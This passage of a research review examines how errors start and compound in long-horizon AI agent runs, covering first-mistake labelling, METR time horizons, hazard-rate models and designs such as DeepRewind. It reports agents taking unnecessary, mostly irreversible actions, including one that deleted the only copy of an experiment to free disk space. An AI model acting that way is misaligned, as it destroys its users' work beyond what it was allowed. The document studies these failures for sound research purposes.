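So even in computer use, a typical streak of wrong steps lasts only two or three steps. The step counts that Rahman and colleagues give imply that runs with any mistakes averaged about 7.5 wrong steps in computer use and 2.8 in software engineering. At these streak lengths, that means about three streaks per run in computer use and fewer than two in software engineering. On average, then, a failing agent makes a few wrong moves, works correctly for a while and goes wrong again.

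The jump from 3.0 to 40.4 per cent does not prove that one error causes the next. Suppose an agent gets 1 per cent of its steps wrong in nine runs out of ten, and 40 per cent wrong in the tenth because the task is much harder, but no error affects the step after it. Across all ten runs, errors would still follow 3.5 per cent of the correct steps and 33 per cent of the wrong ones, because most of the wrong steps come from the hard task. Differences between tasks could therefore produce much of the real pattern.

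The labelling may have added to it. An annotator who traces a chain of decisions back from a failed test is likely to mark neighbouring steps, and Li and colleagues' rule was to label ambiguous steps as incorrect.

Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment gives better evidence that errors cause further errors, because the experimenters controlled the share of errors in the history. The judgments about inherited faults also support this. Originating faults fell from 58 per cent of the mistakes in the first third of a run to 46 per cent in the middle and 39 per cent in the last third. But a language model made those judgments, and it may be more likely to link a mistake to an earlier one when there are more earlier ones.

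### Correct steps in a lost run

A streak of errors can end even though the run has not recovered, because whether a step counts as an error depends on the evidence the agent had. Suppose the sales agent has wrongly concluded that the file is damaged. It requests a fresh copy from the right server, imports it with a valid command and checks that the row counts match. These steps all follow correctly from the false premise, but none brings the agent closer to finding the real fault.

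Zhao and colleagues describe a real case in which an agent had to build a website inside a code repository. Its command to enter the repository failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote every page of the site in the wrong directory. The first error appeared at step 23, when it tried to save the finished work to the repository, 21 steps after the failed command.

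Rahman and colleagues call a failure silent when the last step of the run looked correct. About 84 per cent of failed runs in software engineering and computer use were silent, so anyone who inspects only the end of a failed run will usually find nothing wrong. The definition also includes failed runs with no wrong steps. Four in five of all the steps in runs with a mistake also looked correct, by a rough calculation from their counts, so the last step was about as likely to look right as any other.

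Steps that look correct can also do damage. In a separate audit, Rahman and colleagues identified 65 unsafe actions, such as overwriting files or deleting databases. None was necessary for the task, three quarters were irreversible, and 54 per cent were in steps labelled "correct". One agent solved its task, but when it ran out of disk space along the way, it cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment.

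### Failures without a first mistake

The annotators found no first mistake in 588 of the failed runs, about 43 per cent. Rahman and colleagues describe these failures as building up gradually and exclude them from the analysis of what happens after a first mistake.

Some of them may be cases of accumulated risk. An agent whose every step is reasonable and very likely right will still probably get one wrong over a long run, as with the hundred copied tables. An annotator who judges each step on the evidence available at the time would find no mistake to mark. But the data do not separate these cases from errors the annotators missed or tasks beyond the model's ability.

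The size of this group also depends on the labelling rules. Zhao and colleagues used hindsight to identify the error that determined the outcome in each of their 1,184 failed runs, many of which came from Li and colleagues' collection. About a third of these decisive errors came from missing knowledge or skill, and another 9 per cent came mostly from obstacles in the environment. An agent can run into either without misjudging its evidence.

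### False claims and poor plans

A first mistake can be a false claim that the agent has accepted, a poor plan, or a badly written command. The table shows the five families of mistake that matter most here. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Family | Share of all mistakes | Originating faults within the family | Share of all originating faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 45.1% | 35% | 35% |
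| Planning | 24.0% | 46% | 24% |
| Reasoning | 10.8% | 69% | 16% |
| Tools and environment | 6.9% | 75% | 11% |
| Memory | 1.2% | 74% | 2% |

Reasoning and memory faults usually arose on their own, whereas about two thirds of action faults resulted from earlier faults. Rahman and colleagues conclude from this that failures begin before the actions, in false beliefs and faulty assumptions. That is true of the typical reasoning fault, but action faults are so common that they still account for more of the faults that arose on their own than any other family. Of the first mistakes alone, 46 per cent were in reasoning or planning and 24 per cent were in action.

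Accepted false claims probably fall mostly in the reasoning family, which includes false assumptions and wrong diagnoses, and the tools family, which includes wrong assumptions about the installed software. Together these families accounted for a little over a quarter of the originating faults. The list of types also included overconfidence, but the model never used it and probably filed such cases under other types.

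A second classification gives false claims a much smaller role. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected 3,132 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms, of which 1,995 failed. A language model assigned each failure to one of seven categories. In a trial on 40 runs, it agreed with a human expert at 0.84, and two experts agreed with each other at 0.61. Planning errors led in every domain, from 37 per cent of failures on operating systems to 95 per cent with the robot arms. False assumptions caused between 1.4 and 7.5 per cent of the failures on websites and databases, depending on the model. (The text gives the models as GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, but one caption names two older models.)

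One of the seven categories, "history error accumulation", is nearly the same as compounding error. It accounted for one of the 1,282 failures on operating systems (0.1 per cent) and none elsewhere. This low count does not show that compounding is rare, because each run counts towards only one category, and in their worked examples Wang and colleagues choose the most immediate cause at the point where the run went wrong. A run that began with a poor plan and then relied on it for 30 steps would count as a planning error.

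False claims are far more prominent in the study by Zhao and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and people made the final decisions. False premises caused the most decisive errors, 30.7 per cent. In one example, the system reported that sudo, the program that grants administrator rights, was not installed. The agent concluded that it had no permission to create the directory it needed and built everything somewhere else. In another 12 per cent of failures, the agent misread output, ignored contrary evidence or acted before making a basic check. On a broad reading, about 43 per cent of the decisive errors involved a claim the agent should have doubted.

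The estimates differ so much partly because one failure can fit several descriptions. If the sales agent keeps importing a file that was never damaged, it holds a false belief, follows a plan that cannot work and repeats a useless action. "Flawed strategy" was the most common detailed type in Rahman and colleagues' data, and some of those strategies must have been based on a false claim. A better test would be to correct the false claim, leave everything else in the run unchanged and see whether the agent then succeeds, because relabelling the same records will not settle the matter.

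A poor plan can also ruin a run in which the agent has all the facts. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the small model Llama 3.1 8B answered questions by moving through a network of facts that always contained a route to the answer. When the model chose each move by how promising it looked at the time, it often began with an attractive move that led nowhere, and it rarely recovered. This method did as well as one that looked ahead when the experimenters forced a correct first move, but every method failed when they forced a bad one. Marking conclusions as uncertain would not have helped, because the fault was in how the model compared its options.

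### Finding the first mistake automatically

People cannot read every run, so Rahman and colleagues tested whether language models could find the first mistake. They gave six models runs from TRAVERSE, a benchmark of 1,423 labelled runs. The table shows how often each model named the right step, or one within three steps of it, in runs that contained a mistake.

| Model | Software, exact | Software, within 3 | Computer use, exact | Computer use, within 3 |
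|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 53.5% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 39.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 41.9% |

On the much shorter science runs, the models identified the exact step of the first mistake in 37 to 63 per cent of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 did worst on software, largely because it reported no mistake in about two thirds of the runs that had one. Stronger models have come out since this test, and a second person would not always have picked the same step. Even so, a developer could not have relied on any of these models to find where a long run went wrong.

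Rahman and colleagues found that the models were better at judging whether a run contained a mistake than at locating it. They scored this with F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged runs that really had a mistake) and recall R (the share of runs with a mistake that the model flagged):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The best F1 score was 0.88 in computer use and 0.70 in software engineering. But 75 per cent of the computer-use runs contained a mistake, so a judge that flagged every run would have a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.86. Flagging every run in software engineering would score 0.68. The models scored clearly higher than this baseline only in science, with 0.80 against 0.54.

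Training on labelled runs worked better than using a larger model. Rahman and colleagues built Scout, a verifier with 4 billion parameters that labels each step of a run as correct or incorrect. They trained it first on written analyses of 1,904 runs and then by reinforcement learning. Most steps are correct, so the reward had to discourage Scout from approving everything. The main part of the reward multiplied Scout's accuracy on correct steps by its accuracy on wrong steps. Approving every step of a flawed run therefore scores zero on this part, whereas averaging the two accuracies would have given 0.5. A verifier that labels 90 per cent of the correct steps and 60 per cent of the wrong ones accurately scores 0.54. A smaller part of the reward was for the right verdict on the whole run.

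Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located first mistakes better than the large models, including in science, which was not in its training data. They also used it to choose the best of several attempts at a task.

| Benchmark | Tasks solved in one attempt | Attempt chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Attempt chosen by Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 81.8% | 84.3% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.6% | 75.8% | 78.0% |

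The gain on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is seven or eight of its 89 tasks. On the science benchmark, the success rate rose from 50.1 to 53.2 per cent. Scout needs only an overall judgment of each run to choose an attempt, so these gains do not show that it found the step where the rejected attempts went wrong.

Catching a mistake while the agent can still correct it is even harder. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read unfinished runs and say whether each had passed the point of no return. It detected 18 per cent of the runs that had, or 29 per cent when it knew the requirements of the task. It gave a warning before that point in fewer than one failed run in ten. Knowing the requirements helped most when the agent had ignored one of them, raising detection from 3 to 22 per cent. For false premises, detection rose from 15 to 32 per cent.

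## Does success fall exponentially with task length?

Finding the first mistake in a run requires careful reading, and careful readers disagree about where it is. Recording a task's length and whether the agent solved it is much easier. If mistakes accumulate during a run, the success rate should fall as tasks get longer, and the shape of the decline may partly show how they accumulate.

### The independent-step model

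Suppose a task has N steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and it needs all of them. Then

P(success) = pᴺ.

With p = 0.99, as with the hundred copied tables, the chance of success drops just below one half at 69 steps. Doubling the number of steps squares the chance of success. Cutting the error rate to one in a thousand delays the drop below one half to 693 steps, about ten times as many.

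The formula rests on four assumptions:

- The task fails if any single step fails.
- The chance of getting a step right, given that everything before it was right, is the same throughout the run.
- The agent never repairs an error.
- The task fixes the number of steps in advance. (Real agents that get stuck take more steps, so a long run can be the result of errors as well as a cause of them.)

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give a more general formula that drops the assumption of equal steps. Let hₜ be the hazard rate at step t, which is the chance of failing there given no failure so far. The chance of getting through N steps is then

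S(N) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_N).

When failure is final, success falls exponentially with task length if the hazard rate is constant. If the hazard rate falls during a task, agents succeed at long tasks more often than the exponential curve predicts, and if it rises, they succeed less often.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which METR would expect it to succeed half the time. Length here means the time a human expert takes. METR pays experts to attempt most of the tasks, has the agent attempt each task six times, and fits a curve of the form

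P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / T)ᵝ),

where t is the human time, T is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
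| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR published the first four figures in January 2026, when it enlarged its collection to 228 tasks and put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. The last figure comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, does not take it literally, because the collection has few very long tasks and the best models had solved nearly all of it. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated how long the rest would take them. In May 2026 METR added results for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

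METR updated its evaluations in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse at work that calls for judgment. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

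A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. Difficulty is measured by how long the task takes skilled people who are new to it, so an employee who knows the code would be quicker. METR says that a thousand separate one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because the parts of a long task have to fit together.

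The exact values also depend on how one treats the human data. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation.

### One hazard rate for the whole task

If an agent can do eight hours of work, why can't it do sixteen by working twice? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, answers with the simplest possible model. The agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task, so its success rate decays like a radioactive substance:

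S(t) = 2^(−t/T).

The time horizon T is then a half-life. An agent that completes a day's work half the time completes two days' work a quarter of the time.

The exponential model also predicts that an agent's 80 per cent horizon is ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times its 50 per cent horizon, and that its 99 per cent horizon is about one seventieth of its 50 per cent horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the time were 15 minutes for 80 per cent success and 59 minutes for 50 per cent, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error of the predicted 0.32.

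Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one subtask means failing the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He presents the fit as a rough regularity and calls for a formal statistical test.

People did not fit the pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and still more than 20 per cent of the time at around 12 hours. A constant hazard would halve their success every 1.5 hours and leave them with 0.4 per cent. (Ord's essay gives 6.25 per cent, which is an arithmetical slip, so the gap is wider than it appears there.)

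### A hazard rate that declines

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. Gus Hamilton had refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ).

Here λ sets the time scale and k determines how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant when k = 1, which gives Ord's exponential curve. It rises when k is above 1 and falls when k is below 1. The estimates of k persuaded Ord because they were significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would have been weak evidence, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

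For most agents k was about 0.6, so the hazard per minute falls by about a quarter each time the task doubles in length. As models improved, k hardly changed, and the progress came from changes in λ that lowered the hazard at all task lengths. For humans k was about 0.37, so their success falls off more slowly on very long tasks.

METR's curve also implies a declining hazard on long tasks. With β = 1, close to the value implied by Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two horizons, the hazard per minute is 1/(T + t), so it halves by the time t reaches the horizon T. The next table compares the three curves for an imaginary agent with a 50 per cent horizon of ten hours.

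| Curve | 2.5-hour task | 20-hour task | 40-hour task | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 84% | 25% | 6% | 9 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 74% | 35% | 20% | 31 seconds |
| METR's curve, β = 1 | 80% | 33% | 20% | 6 minutes |

The Weibull curve and METR's curve nearly agree on long tasks, but not on how short a task must be for the agent to be reliable. Ord reports that, when fitted to real data, they differ by a factor of 20 on the 99 per cent horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds 99 per cent of the time. METR's curve fits slightly better, but Ord finds the Weibull curve slightly more plausible before seeing the data, and the data cannot settle which is right. Nobody has measured the high-reliability part of the curve, which a retailer would need when deciding whether to let an agent delete a database.

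### Easy and hard tasks in one average

METR's data record whether each run succeeded, not how the hazard changed during the run, and the curve compares short tasks with different, longer tasks. The curve therefore does not show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, as might happen if it came to understand the task.

A falling average can then arise without any task becoming safer. Suppose half of all tasks have a hazard of 1 per cent per step and half have 10 per cent, and neither ever changes. At the first step, the average hazard is 5.5 per cent. After 20 steps, 82 per cent of the runs on easy tasks are still going, but only 12 per cent of those on hard tasks. The average hazard among the survivors is

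(0.82 × 0.01 + 0.12 × 0.10) / (0.82 + 0.12) ≈ 0.022.

It has fallen to 2.2 per cent because most of the hard tasks have dropped out. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. The same effect may explain part of the human curve, which pools people of different ability.

The average hazard can fall even when the hazard rises on every task. If the hazard grows steadily over the first 20 steps, from 1 to 1.5 per cent on easy tasks and from 10 to 15 per cent on hard ones, the average among the survivors still falls from 5.5 to about 2.6 per cent. A declining hazard in METR's data is therefore compatible with agents that get worse the longer they work.

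Tasks do differ this much. METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to the model's horizon as first measured. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, never succeeded on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, six attempts at each would have produced all successes and all failures on only about one task in 64 each.

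An older result, cited in *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), supports the same conclusion. On a benchmark of retail customer service, GPT-4o solved 61 per cent of tasks in a single attempt and 25 per cent in all eight of its attempts. If its chance of success had been 61 per cent on every task, it would have solved only 2 per cent of them all eight times.

Much of what looks like a half-life therefore comes from the boundary between tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't. Consistent failure can still result from accepting a false claim. An agent that makes the same wrong diagnosis every time it reads a certain log will fail that task six times out of six.

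### Working time and number of steps

Task length is human time in METR's curves, but the number of steps the agent takes in the independent-step model. Khanal and colleagues found that document-processing tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same human length need 15 to 25. If each call had a 2 per cent chance of ruining the task, an agent would succeed 89 per cent of the time with 6 calls and 67 per cent with 20. The hazard per human minute would then fall with task length in a collection whose longer tasks included more document processing, even if the hazard per call stayed the same.

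Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Across the 2-to-30-minute range, an agent would seem to face almost no added risk per minute, for reasons unrelated to how it handles its own mistakes.

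Khanal and colleagues ran ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, with 23,392 runs across two set-ups. They report that reliability falls faster than the independent-step model predicts. They treat long tasks as four times as long as short ones. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8 per cent of the short tasks, so the independent-step model predicts that it would solve 0.758⁴, or 33 per cent, of the long ones, but it solved 22.2 per cent.

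That comparison looks different when extended to all ten models and to the longest tasks, with a factor of eight. The last column below is calculated from their results.

| Human time | Average success | Models that beat the independent-step prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | (starting point) |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 4 of 10 |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% | 8 of 10 |
| Over 120 minutes | 52.1% | 10 of 10 |

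Success falls steeply at first and then stops falling. On the longest tasks, every model did better than the formula predicts, which is the pattern a falling hazard produces. The factors of two, four and eight also make the decline look steeper than it is, because the human times grow faster than that.

Averages over all the tasks hide how much the decline with task length varies between kinds of work. When Khanal and colleagues gave credit for partly finished tasks, software scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document-processing scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

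### Reliability that worsens within a run

Success can fall below the independent-step model's prediction only if agents make their first fatal error sooner than the model predicts, either because long tasks have harder steps or because agents become less reliable before anything has gone wrong. Khanal and colleagues instead attribute the steeper declines to agents' tendency to stay with a wrong hypothesis once they have formed it. As stated, this explanation fails because the model already assumes that a single error is fatal, so persistence after an error can't lower success any further.

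Their data give some support to the idea that longer tasks have harder steps. GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete the first subtask in 1 per cent of its short runs and 25 per cent of its longest ones. For DeepSeek V3, the share rose from 2 to 11 per cent. Such early failures suggest that the longer tasks were harder from the start.

An experimenter can separate length from difficulty by varying how many times an agent repeats one kind of step. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, did this with nine models and four artificial tasks. In one task, the agent follows a hidden chain of links by inspecting each node to find the next. The agent can't plan the route, and every step is the same kind. The last column gives the success rate expected at 16 steps if doubling the length from 8 steps squares the success rate.

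| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 16 steps, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

For three of these models, success fell well below the expected rate, so the hazard must have risen with length. The rates appear to come from only about 15 attempts each, but the gap between 0.13 and 0.76 is too large to be chance. Formatting errors may have caused some of the fall. Across the study, 21 per cent of runs included output that the software could not read as a valid action, and this happened more often on longer tasks. The models are also far weaker than the best agents of late 2026, so the task length at which their success collapses is weak evidence about current systems.

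Across all four tasks, an exponential curve best fit the decline in success in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Mittal nevertheless concludes that the hazard rises within runs, because the share of correct steps fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. But that share is not a hazard rate, and it would fall even under a constant hazard, because in a task such as keeping a running balance, one wrong entry can make every later balance wrong. With a constant hazard of 2 per cent per step and no repair, 90 per cent of runs would still be correct at step 5 and 60 per cent at step 25.

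In the same paper, Mittal reports an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects success rates of 0.42 at 8 steps and 0.24 at 100. If every step had a reliability of 0.61, the success rate would be 0.02 at 8 steps and practically zero at 100. The projected rates could be averages of many separate curves, some for models and tasks with almost perfect reliability. They imply a hazard of about 10 per cent per step over the first 8 steps and 0.6 per cent after that, although Mittal argues that the hazard rises.

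Mittal also asked whether the number of steps or the length of the context lowers success. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36 per cent when the model kept its full history, and by about half when it kept only a short window and a carried-over state. Success therefore fell faster with the shortened history. Shortening the history had helped in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, but there the model needed only its last reply.

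The best evidence that agents get worse within a run is Sinha and colleagues' experiment, in which length and earlier errors each lowered turn accuracy. The clustering of wrong steps in ordinary runs is weaker evidence. Neither conflicts with Ord's revised view, because the hazard within each run can rise even if the hazard across a collection of tasks falls.

### A few decisive steps

A different objection to pᴺ is that most steps hardly matter. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, make it about the text a model writes, where the steps are tokens. They argue that only some 5 to 10 per cent of tokens depend on distant parts of the context, and that these carry most of the risk. The others follow from grammar and the surrounding words, and become easier to predict as the text grows. With k key tokens among n,

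P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where e_key and e_non are the error rates of the two groups. Everything then depends on how k grows. If it rises in proportion to n, the decline is exponential as before. If it rises with the logarithm of n, the decline follows a much gentler power law. If a text needs only a fixed number of key decisions and the error rate of the other tokens goes to zero, reliability stops falling at all.

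Arbuzov and colleagues describe their model as a synthesis of other people's findings. Nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, and a token is not an agent's step. The reasoning carries over to agents all the same. Take a run of 100 steps in which 5 are decisive and succeed with probability 0.95, while the other 95 succeed with probability 0.999:

0.95⁵ × 0.999⁹⁵ ≈ 0.77 × 0.91 ≈ 0.70.

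An agent with 100 equally risky steps and the same average error rate would succeed about as often, with probability 0.71. But if the run doubles in length, the probability falls to 0.64 if there are still only 5 decisive steps, and to 0.50 if the decisive steps double as well.

The conclusion that an input file is damaged is a decisive step because the plan for the rest of the run follows from it. An investigation may contain two or three such conclusions and a hundred routine commands, and its risk depends much more on the conclusions than on the commands. But in the job with the hundred copied tables, every step is decisive, so k equals n.

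Arbuzov and colleagues add that errors at key points tend to differ between attempts, so a majority vote over several attempts can remove them. When the model lacks a fact, every attempt goes wrong in the same way and voting doesn't help. GPT-5 failed every attempt at a third of tasks, which suggests that this limit matters for agents.

### Mistakes that an agent can repair

The remaining assumption is that errors are final. Wang and colleagues replace it with a model in which a run is always in one of three states:

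- clean, with no outstanding error
- contaminated, with an error that the agent could still repair
- failed, with no way back

At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated. Wang and colleagues use q = 0.03 and b = 0.05 as an illustration, without fitting them to data. If the agent never repairs a contaminated run (r = 0), the chance that a run is clean after 100 steps is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 0.05. With r = 0.25, it is 0.58.

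Even in this simple model, the hazard is not constant at first. A run can't fail until it has become contaminated, so the hazard starts at zero and grows as hidden errors build up, although the steps get no harder. Without repair, it reaches about 1 per cent by step 10 and 2.5 per cent by step 50, and levels off at 3 per cent. With r = 0.25, it settles at roughly 0.5 per cent within about ten steps, and success then declines almost exactly exponentially.

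This undercuts the inference Ord drew from the half-life. Success would fall exponentially if agents never recovered from mistakes, but also if they recovered at a steady rate. The success rates below compare an agent that often makes mistakes and repairs many of them with one that seldom makes mistakes and never repairs any. A run counts as successful if it ends with no unrepaired mistakes.

| Steps | q = 0.03, r = 0.25 | q = 0.0054, r = 0 |
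|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 200 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

The confidence intervals METR reports are too wide to distinguish these agents by their curves. But only the agent that never repairs errors treats each false conclusion as settled. If it learned to repair errors at a rate of 0.25 per step, its success at 100 steps would rise from 0.58 to 0.90. The other agent already repairs errors at that rate and would gain more from making fewer mistakes.

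Improvement over time is just as ambiguous. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper in which METR introduced time horizons, attributes their growth mainly to "greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes". The horizon lengthens whether greater reliability lowers q or better adaptation raises r. Humans' lower k also does not show that people repair more of their errors, because a mixture of abilities or tasks would lower k too.

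Estimating r requires examining what happens within runs. Wang and colleagues had a Claude model read 95 failed runs by teams of agents and trace each failure to its origin, which was typically about a fifth of the way through the run. Evidence against the error appeared before the end in 72 per cent of the runs, and in 88 per cent of those no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31 per cent of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Responses typically changed the next action but not the belief behind it.

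These figures describe agents that had accepted a false claim and would not reopen it, but we can't estimate r from them because the sample included only failed runs and so left out those in which a repair had saved the task. Wang and colleagues' only human check of their labels was a comparison with existing ones. The two sets differed by at most one step in 59 per cent of 88 runs.

Success curves do limit how many failures can be blamed on accepted false claims. If an agent solves 90 per cent of 100-step tasks, those claims can have caused at most the 10 per cent of runs that failed. Measuring their actual share requires an experiment that holds the tasks fixed and changes only what the agent takes for granted.

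## Designs that keep conclusions open to revision

A false conclusion does less damage if the agent's software records what depends on it, passes its uncertainty on to later steps, or tests it before any later step uses it. Researchers have tried all three approaches. Most of the gains are modest, and the resources required vary widely.

### A record of reasons

In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that stores the reasons for every belief another program holds. A belief is "in" if the program currently holds it and "out" if it does not. A reason lists beliefs that must be in and can also list beliefs that must be out. This second list lets the program make default assumptions, which it holds until it learns otherwise.

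The table shows this applied to the first fault in the sales report. The agent assumes the file is damaged, then compares it with the shops' own copy and finds that the two match.

| Entry | Reason | Before the comparison | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file is smaller than usual | Seen in the log | in | in |
| The file matches the shops' copy | Seen in the comparison | out | in |
| The file is damaged | "Smaller than usual" is in and "matches" is out | in | out |
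| Plan: import a fresh copy | "Damaged" is in | in | out |
| Draft message blaming the file | "Damaged" is in | in | out |
| The reporting script is sound | Its tests passed | in | in |

The system retracts the claim of damage, along with the plan and the message that depend on it, but still accepts the conclusion about the script. It keeps the retracted entries on record. If the agent discovers that it compared the wrong day's copy, it withdraws the match, and the system restores the claim of damage, the plan and the message without any new reasoning.

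A failed repair is harder to handle. Suppose the agent skips the comparison, imports a fresh copy, and the report is still wrong. The system can trace the contradiction to two assumptions, that the file was damaged and that the import would fix it, and must withdraw at least one. But without probabilities, the reasons don't show which one is better to withdraw. Doyle's system also relied on the other program to supply its reasons explicitly. A language model writes prose, so something has to extract the reasons from it and may miss some.

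### DeepRewind

Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPREWIND*, used language models to keep such a record for agents that search the web and write research reports. They added the record to an existing agent, Open Deep Research. It is a graph of sources, evidence, claims, hypotheses, assumptions, commitments, plans and pieces of the draft, with links showing which items support, contradict or depend on others. The model can revise its own claims and plans but cannot create or alter sources and evidence, a separation much like Kyburg's between evidence and practical certainties.

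Before the agent commits to a claim, GPT-4o predicts how the graph would change. DeepRewind then scores how hard the commitment would be to undo:

R = (κ + λ + γ) / 3.

- κ measures how far the commitment would narrow the field of competing hypotheses.
- λ is the share of the evidence about the claim that contradicts it.
- γ is the cost of recovery, 0.15 for each later item that would need redoing, up to a maximum of 1.

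If T is the estimated chance that later research would expose a contradiction, the agent may commit only when

R × (1 − T) ≤ 0.35.

DeepRewind also blocks any claim with substantial evidence on both sides and a belief close to one half.

The second fault in the sales report has four possible causes. Settling on the damaged file would remove all the uncertainty about which one is right, which gives a κ of about 0.75. If a fifth of the evidence points the other way and four later items would depend on the claim, R is (0.75 + 0.2 + 0.6) / 3, or about 0.52. The result is 0.26 when T is 0.5, so the agent commits, but 0.46 when T is 0.1, so it has to keep looking.

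After a commitment to a claim, DeepRewind checks for strong contradicting evidence from a reliable source. If it finds some and belief in the claim has fallen below one half, it withdraws the commitment and any reasons that served only that commitment. It marks the plans and drafts that depended on the commitment as stale and keeps findings with independent support. This rollback needs no further model calls.

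In one worked example, an agent asks whether renewables with storage or a mix including nuclear power would better support a net-zero electricity grid. It gives renewables 0.62 and the mix 0.38. The stability theory would let the agent settle on renewables, because 0.62 is more than 0.38. DeepRewind recommends searching for evidence about extreme weather before settling.

### What the gate and the rollback achieved

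Abaskohi and colleagues tested DeepRewind with four models on two benchmarks of 100 research tasks each. It raised recall, the share of the reference findings that appeared in the agent's report, by an average of 3.6 percentage points. Precision rose by 3.1 points. The best model, GPT-5.4, still found only 40 per cent of the reference findings on the easier benchmark. DeepRewind added only about 6 per cent to the input text and 14 per cent to the running time.

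With GPT-4o as the agent, DeepRewind reduced the share of accepted commitments that later evidence overturned from 31.7 to 13.1 per cent. An agent could also lower this share by avoiding risky claims or by failing to find evidence against its claims. Recall improved, which suggests that DeepRewind did more than this, but the improvement was much smaller.

In another test, the researchers planted evidence before the agent began its research. They counted a run as resisting if the agent did not adopt the planted position without first finding independent support on the web.

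| Planted evidence | Resisted, original agent | Resisted, DeepRewind | Recall, original agent | Recall, DeepRewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 16.2% | 19.6% |
| Supports the starting claim | 43.8% | 72.4% | 14.6% | 18.8% |
| Contradicts the starting claim | 38.2% | 76.0% | 13.5% | 18.2% |
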